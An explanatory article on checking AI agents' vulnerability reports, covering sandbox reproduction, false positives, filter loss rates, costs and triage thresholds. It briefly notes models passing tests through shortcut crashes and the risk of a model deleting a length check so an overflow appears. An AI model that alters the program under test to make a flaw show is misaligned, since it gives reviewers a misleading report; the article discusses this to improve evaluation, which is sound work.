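OpenAI tells customers that validation means trying to reproduce a flaw in an isolated environment, but the instructions also allow an assessment without any execution. Allowing this is sensible, but it makes the word "validated" ambiguous, so a reader should check which method the agent used. Techzine reports that Codex Security logs findings that fail the sandbox test, so developers can look for real flaws among them.

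OpenAI reported that the product's false positive rates fell by more than half across all repositories during the trial period. The company had also improved how customers supply information about their projects, so the drop can't be attributed to the tests alone.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Naptime's early trials provide the clearest measurement of invalid successes. Glazunov and Brand used a set of small generated programs from Meta in which any crash counted as success. Some of the programs contained a function that deliberately aborted when it read a non-hexadecimal character. A model could crash those programs with almost any text without reaching the memory error the task was about.

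The researchers removed this shortcut and reran the test. The table shows the scores with 20 attempts per task, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by more than a quarter, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's barely changed. These models are long out of date, and the comparison covers only one kind of wrong crash, but it is still a reason to be wary of any success rate calculated by counting crashes without checking their causes. Anthropic's 112 confirmed Firefox bugs are much better evidence because Mozilla's developers examined them. However, that figure leaves out attempts that never produced a crash, so it doesn't give the share of the model's proofs of concept that were valid.

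The SQLite crash also came from an internal check. Debug builds contain assertions, which abort the program if a condition the programmer expects to hold is false. Release builds usually leave them out. In this case the result was worse in the release build, where the program went on to write before the start of an array and damaged a pointer. In other programs, the code after a failed assertion may handle the unexpected value safely, so a tester who sees only a failed assertion should repeat the test on a release build.

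A test can appear to confirm a flaw when it has only detected its own data. Agarwal describes a proof of concept that was supposed to show the cryptographic library wolfSSL leaking a value. The test program had computed the same kind of value for its own use, and it detected that value instead. Running the test without calling the library would probably have exposed the mistake.

Changing the program is riskier still. If a model deletes the length check from `handle_request` to make testing easier, the overflow will appear, but in an altered version of the program that nobody uses. Mozilla nevertheless allows some changes to Firefox's source code. Firefox handles web pages in a restricted process, called a sandbox, and a more privileged parent process controls the rest of the browser. When the model looks for a way out of the sandbox, it plays the part of an attacker who has already taken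 over the restricted process. It may therefore change code that runs only there, because such an attacker could do the same. It must not change the parent process, which the attack is supposed to defeat.

Other Firefox tests replaced something outside the browser's own logic. One intercepted network lookups to imitate a malicious server, and another patched the colour picker to imitate a user choosing a colour. Both are reasonable, because an attacker can run a server and a user can pick a colour. A test doesn't confirm a report unless the attacker can bring about every condition the test sets up, such as having an administrator's password or a modified settings file.

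### What a failed attempt shows

A test that finds nothing may have missed a real flaw. Google's team tried to rediscover the SQLite flaw with AFL, a well-known fuzzer, and failed after 150 hours of processor time, even though the starting examples contained the necessary keywords. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source projects, had also missed the flaw because its build of SQLite didn't include the faulty extension. A second test program contained an older version of the function without the bug.

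Tests that run every line of a program can still miss a real flaw. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe an overflow in CGIF, a library for GIF images, that depends on a particular sequence of compression steps. Tests could run every line and take every branch without producing that sequence. Claude found the overflow by working out how the compression algorithm could make data larger instead of smaller.

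In the colour-management library lcms2, reviewers rejected a real integer overflow because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 MB, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Agarwal then had another agent search for different image dimensions. It found a 4.8 KB file that triggered the same flaw, which later received a CVE number.

The detector has blind spots too. Suppose a programmer adds a second field to the record:

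```c
struct user {
    char name[32];
    int is_admin;
};
```

If the length check is missing, a name of 33 characters overwrites part of `is_admin`. AddressSanitizer normally doesn't report this, because the write stays inside the same record. The program keeps running, perhaps with an ordinary user marked as an administrator. A tester would have to check the value of `is_admin` afterwards.

Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations, are hard to reproduce. If a race goes wrong in one run out of a thousand, there is still about a 37% chance that a thousand independent runs will all miss it. Testers can improve the odds by making the dangerous moment last longer. In one Firefox test, the model sent thousands of certificate hashes to slow down a copying loop, which gave another operation time to interfere. Adding a pause to the browser's privileged code would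 be less convincing, because the tester would still have to show that the same order of events can occur without the pause.

Code that depends on hardware raises a similar difficulty. A driver may run only when a certain device is attached. An emulator can replace the device, but it behaves as its programmer assumed the real one would. A crash with the emulator is good evidence only if a real or malicious device could send the same data. For unusual processor types, OpenAI's agent can use a constraint solver to check for possible overflows, but the conditions given to the solver must still be right.

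A failed test can still be useful. The OpenSSL test refuted a report because the report predicted a specific difference and the test measured it. A failure is also informative when the tester can see what caused it. Mozilla's logs contained many attempts to escape the sandbox by altering JavaScript's built-in objects in the parent process. They failed because Mozilla had already frozen those objects. For `save_name`, test B shows only that one 40-character name causes no overflow, but a debugger can show that the program stopped at the length check. Together with the code of that check, this rules out an overflow from any longer name on the same path.

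### Evidence for flaws that don't crash

Memory errors are unusually well suited to testing. False reports of them are also common, and Cloudflare found consistently more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages. In a logic flaw, the program breaks a rule about what it should do without performing any operation that a detector could recognise as forbidden. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect way of checking reports does not work for such flaws.

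*Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities*, from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, lists observable effects that can replace a crash as evidence of a flaw in a web application. Each effect can also have harmless causes, which a tester needs to rule out.

| Reported flaw | Evidence | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection with no visible output | The server is repeatedly slower for the test input than for harmless ones | A busy server or a slow network |
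| A server that an attacker can make contact other systems | A request from it arrives at a machine that the tester controls | Another service, such as a link preview, sent the request |
| Cross-site scripting | The script runs in a real browser | It runs only for the person who entered it |
| Missing access check | One account can read another's private test data | The data is shared, or the account has special rights |

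XBOW used timing to check a report on Z-Push, a server that synchronises email and calendars with phones. An agent flagged possible SQL injection because the login behaved strangely. The system then sent requests that should cause a delay if the flaw was real, along with inputs known to be safe. It reported the flaw only after the delays were consistent. XBOW doesn't give the number of requests or the size of the delays.

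Repeating a timing test helps less when the delays are not independent. If a harmless request is slow 5% of the time and the delays are independent, five slow responses in a row would happen by chance only about once in three million tries. But a busy server may be slow for a whole minute, which could delay all five responses, so the tester should alternate suspicious and harmless requests.

Testing access control requires knowing who is allowed to see what. A test may show that customer A can open customer B's order, but that is a flaw only if A wasn't supposed to see it, and A might have permission, perhaps as B's colleague. A good test therefore uses accounts with known roles and a record that only one of them may read. It should also confirm that the permitted account can open the record, since otherwise a broken page could look like a working access check.

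An agent can test for some logic errors by running only a small part of the program. OpenAI gives the example of a web application that checks a redirect address against a list of permitted patterns and then decodes it. The decoded address may be one that the check would have rejected. An agent can run just these two steps on many addresses and look for one that passes the check but leads somewhere the list doesn't permit. It then has to test that address in the complete application, because another safeguard might still reject it.

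Cryptographic code can return a normal-looking answer and still be insecure, so the evidence has to address the specific security property the code is meant to provide. If a certificate check is supposed to reject forgeries, a tester can present a forged certificate and see whether the program accepts it. It is harder to show that an attacker could recover a key after observing many messages, and a short test that fails to recover the key is only weak evidence that the key is safe.

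One of the Firefox reports depended entirely on a judgement about trust. A compromised sandbox process could send any image to the parent process and have it decoded there. To escape the sandbox, an attacker would also need a flaw in an image decoder, which the report described only as a possibility. Mozilla fixed the problem anyway. A test can show that the image reaches the parent process, but deciding whether this should be allowed requires knowing how the browser should divide trust between its processes.

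## What do the filters cost in missed flaws, money and time?

A filter that rejects every report removes all false positives but also misses every real flaw. When Du and colleagues tested detectors on 433 alarms from Tencent's analyser, the small detector LineVul classified them all as false, including the 105 that were real flaws. Because the other 328 were false alarms, its accuracy was still 76%, higher than that of any language model the team tested with a prompt alone. The best of those models reached 72%.

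### Real flaws lost for each false report removed

Sun and colleagues judge a filter by how many real flaws it loses for each false alarm it removes. This ratio needs a baseline, because discarding reports at random also removes some false alarms. On Tencent's alarms, random discarding would lose 0.32 real flaws (105/328) for each false alarm removed, so a useful filter has to lose far fewer.

Some apparent improvements are only slightly better than discarding findings at random. When Chen and colleagues gave a trained model syntax trees instead of source code, its false positives on 2,740 Java programs fell from 1,147 to 773. Its recall also fell, from 0.948 to 0.723, so it found 319 fewer flaws. It lost 0.85 real findings for each false one removed, while random discarding would have lost 1.17. Precision rose from 53.9% to 57.0%.

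Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, had agents judge analysers' alarms on the same 2,740 programs. Four analysers together had flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs. The best combination of model and framework was Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, which lets a model open files and run commands. It reduced the false positive rate from 98.3% to 6.3% but also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws.

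The next table compares these results with those of two filters from earlier sections. The filters were tested on different programs and alarms, so each should be compared with its own random baseline.

| Filter | False reports removed | Real flaws lost | Lost per false report removed | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4, Tencent | 308 | 13 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Java programs | about 1,220 | 314 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
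| Syntax trees instead of source code, Java programs | 374 | 319 | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| Single-case checks of a web scanner's findings | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

### Which flaws do the agents dismiss?

About nine in ten of the real flaws that SWE-agent dismissed were of four kinds. It dismissed 85% of the weak hashing, 77% of the weak encryption, 77% of the trust boundary violations and half of the insecure cookies. Across the other seven kinds, it dismissed only about 2% of real flaws, with rates of 1.1% for SQL injection and 0.4% for cross-site scripting.

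Xiong and Zhang explain that the agent sometimes treated these alarms as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist. The first is partly a dispute about definitions, since a reviewer could reasonably call an outdated hash function a weakness rather than a vulnerability. But a team that wants to know about weak hashing would lose most of those reports, so it could let the agent filter injection alarms and send the cryptographic ones straight to a person.

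The results on real projects show how misleading a single rate can be. The researchers sampled 50 CodeQL alarms from Java projects, of which 31 were false and 19 real. Their abstract highlights a 93.3% recognition rate for false alarms, which GPT-5 achieved in OpenHands, another agent framework. The published percentages imply that it dismissed 28 of 30 false alarms, but also 12 of 18 real ones. These totals are slightly smaller than the sample, presumably because two runs gave no verdict. Dismissing the same number of alarms at random would, on average, have removed 25 false ones and lost 15 real ones.

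DeepSeek Chat in the same framework lost no real flaws but removed only 12 of 31 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of the 31 and lost 2 of 19 real flaws. These figures are rough because there were so few alarms, but the GPT-5 configuration clearly dismissed too many real flaws.

The critics in Agarwal's campaign made the same kind of mistake when they unanimously rejected the lcms2 overflow later assigned CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal acknowledges that the campaign did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many of the other rejected candidates were real flaws.

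A team can estimate how many real flaws a filter rejects by checking a random sample of the rejected reports. If a sample of 30 contains none, the share of real flaws among all rejections is probably below 10%. With roughly 135 rejections, as in Agarwal's campaign, the filter could still have rejected as many as 13 real flaws.

### The cost of a true report

In the 24-project comparison, Codex cost more per report than Claude Code but less per true report. Li and colleagues calculated that Codex cost $2.93 per report and Claude Code $1.77. But 35 of Codex's 44 reports were true, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131, so Codex cost about $3.68 per true report and Claude Code about $8.28.

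Someone also has to check the reports. With *m* for the model's cost per report, *t* for the checking time, *w* for the checker's hourly cost and *p* for precision,

cost per true report = (*m* + *t·w*) / *p*

The table assumes that an hour of checking costs $60.

| Checking time per report | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| none | $3.68 | $8.28 |
| 3 minutes | $7.45 | $22.32 |
| 10 minutes | $16.25 | $55.07 |
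| 25 minutes | $35.11 | $125.25 |

Developers at Tencent told Du and colleagues that checking an alarm takes about 10 minutes, or 20 if a second person checks it too. Li and colleagues needed more than 25 minutes to analyze each report by hand, though they were also classifying causes. At any of these speeds, checking a report by hand costs more than running the models on it, and precision matters more than the models' price per report.

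Agarwal's estimate of about $250 for the whole campaign, or roughly $62 for each of its four CVEs, also leaves out Agarwal's own work over 31 days. Even 20 hours of that work at $60 an hour would bring the total to about $1,450.

Codex has a low cost per true report, but it may find fewer flaws, so it isn't the better choice for every team. On the separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 27 more than Codex, but it made 626 reports and Codex made 355. A team that chose Claude Code would check about ten more reports for each additional flaw. At 10 minutes per report, that is 100 minutes of work, which is worthwhile if the flaw is serious. Some of those reports may also describe real flaws outside the set, which would make the work more worthwhile. Codex found one more flaw than Claude Code in C and C++ but 28 fewer in Java, so the choice may also depend on the language.

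Filters can save many hours of checking. At Tencent, a model took 2 to 110 seconds to judge each alarm and cost at most 12 cents per alarm. Checking all 433 alarms by hand once, at 10 minutes each, would take 72 hours. LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would leave about 112 alarms to check, or 19 hours of work, and the model would cost about $52. It would also discard 13 real flaws, so the team would save about four hours for each flaw it missed. That may be acceptable if the missed flaws cause minor crashes in internal software, but not if they let an attacker take over a server.

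Du and colleagues also report that a model's written explanation cuts the time to check an alarm from about 10 minutes to 3, and that even partly inaccurate explanations help. They don't report whether people who worked faster made more mistakes. This is worth checking because *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on AI advice.

More expensive filtering isn't always more accurate. In the study by Xiong and Zhang, DeepSeek Chat left 11.2% of safe programs flagged after a single prompt and 13.1% when it worked through SWE-agent. In 145 cases, the agent turned a correct dismissal into a false report, often because it had started looking for other problems, such as missing cookie settings, instead of judging the alarm it was given.

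### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a report has probability *p* of being true. Let *F* be the cost of a false report and *M* the extra cost of missing a flaw compared with having it reported. Showing the report costs (1 − *p*)·*F* on average, and hiding it costs *p·M*. The team should see the report if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false report costs $10 of checking time and a missed flaw costs $490, a report is worth keeping when it has more than a 2% chance of being real. The threshold is this low because missing one real flaw costs as much as checking 49 false reports.

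The team's capacity may impose a stricter limit. Here is an invented set of 200 reports, sorted by their chance of being true:

| Chance of being true | Reports | Real flaws expected |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 6% | 50 | 3 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2%, the team would check the first 100 reports and find 21 of the 22 flaws. If it has time for only 50, it should check the first two groups, and will probably miss four flaws. Making time for the third group would cost $470 in false reports and avoid $1,470 in missed flaws. If some flaws would do much more harm than others, the team should rank reports by probability multiplied by harm.

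These probabilities have to come from past results, because reports with a model confidence of 80% may be correct far more or less often than that. A team should check a sample of reports at each confidence level and use the share that proved true.

Taken literally, the formula would justify the 80% confidence threshold in Anthropic's `/security-review` prompt only if a missed flaw did a quarter as much harm as a false report. But a false report can do much more harm than wasting the time it takes to check. Developers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the tool or switch off its warnings, and then they miss true reports too.

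### A release audit and a comment on every change

A pre-release audit can use a low threshold because the people doing it have set aside time to read reports, and a flaw they miss will reach users. At 10 minutes each, they can check about 96 reports in two working days, even if only a few describe real flaws.

Automatic comments on code changes need a much higher confidence threshold than audit reports. Suppose programmers make 200 changes a week and one of them introduces a flaw. If the tool wrongly comments on 5% of the safe changes, it will make about ten false comments a week and at most one true comment. For half of the comments to be true, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.5%, even if the tool caught every flaw. Missing a flaw at this stage also does less harm if an audit can still catch it before release, so the tool should save its less certain reports for the audit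 instead of deleting them.

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a Codex scan for one kind of flaw took 15 minutes and cost $5.38 on average. Repeating the whole scan for each of 200 changes a week would cost about $1,076 a week. Some specialised detectors are too expensive or too slow even for frequent audits. RepoAudit cost up to $1,248 for one project, and LLMDFA took up to 77 hours.

A model that only assigns scores would be better suited to checking every change, because it writes no explanations. Zhao and colleagues propose using theirs to rank the changed functions in a pull request (a set of changes awaiting approval). An agent could then investigate the few with the highest scores.

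### How to test a filter fairly

A fair test runs the old and new methods on the same code and, for a filter, on the same initial reports. It also counts the real flaws each method loses by type, because an overall figure can hide large differences. SWE-agent's overall loss was 22%, but it was reliable on injections and nearly useless on weak hashing.

The test also needs enough real flaws. If a filter keeps all 20 flaws in a test, its true loss rate could still be as high as 14%. To be 95% confident that the filter loses fewer than 5% of flaws, a team needs to test it on about 59 known flaws and have it keep them all.

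Detectors should also be compared at the same number of reports, since a detector can always find more flaws by reporting more. Zhao and colleagues compared their own system with Jev, the commercial scoring model, in this way. At its default threshold, Jev flagged 4,031 of 7,270 functions and missed 39 of 322 flaws. Their system missed 16 with the same number of reports, while picking 4,031 functions at random would have missed about 143. Their system therefore ranked the functions better than Jev did, though most reports from both were false.

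Patched pairs can reveal a weakness that such rankings don't show. One experimental version of the same system had a slightly higher AUROC than the final version, 0.825 against 0.814, but was worse at recognising repairs. It gave the vulnerable function the higher score in only 28% of patched pairs, compared with 48% for the final version.

The team should choose its prompts and thresholds on one set of code and test them on another. In *Trusting the Tool*, for example, the gain from rewording the analyser's notes did not reliably recur on new functions. The researchers had written down their hypotheses before collecting the new data, and they reported the failure.

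Finally, the test should include flaws that became public after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model may repeat an answer from its training data. Using a recent version of a project only partly prevents this. Li and colleagues used versions newer than the models' training data for 21 of their 24 projects or parts of projects, but much of the code in the Linux kernel or Vim is years old.

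Xiong and Zhang ran a stricter test on five C and C++ projects. They used versions from just before security fixes that were made 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. Two people independently labelled 50 CodeQL alarms, 22 as false and 28 as real. SWE-agent removed 21 of the 22 false alarms and one of the 28 real ones. When the researchers gave the model the same files in a single prompt, it also removed one real alarm but only 8 false ones, so the agent's extra steps were worth paying for in this test.

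This is the best evidence that a filter can remove most false alarms and lose few real ones, but it comes from a small sample. With one loss in 28, the true loss rate could be as high as 18%. Some of the alarms concerned unused variables and suspicious comments, which are easier to judge than most security flaws and less serious to miss.
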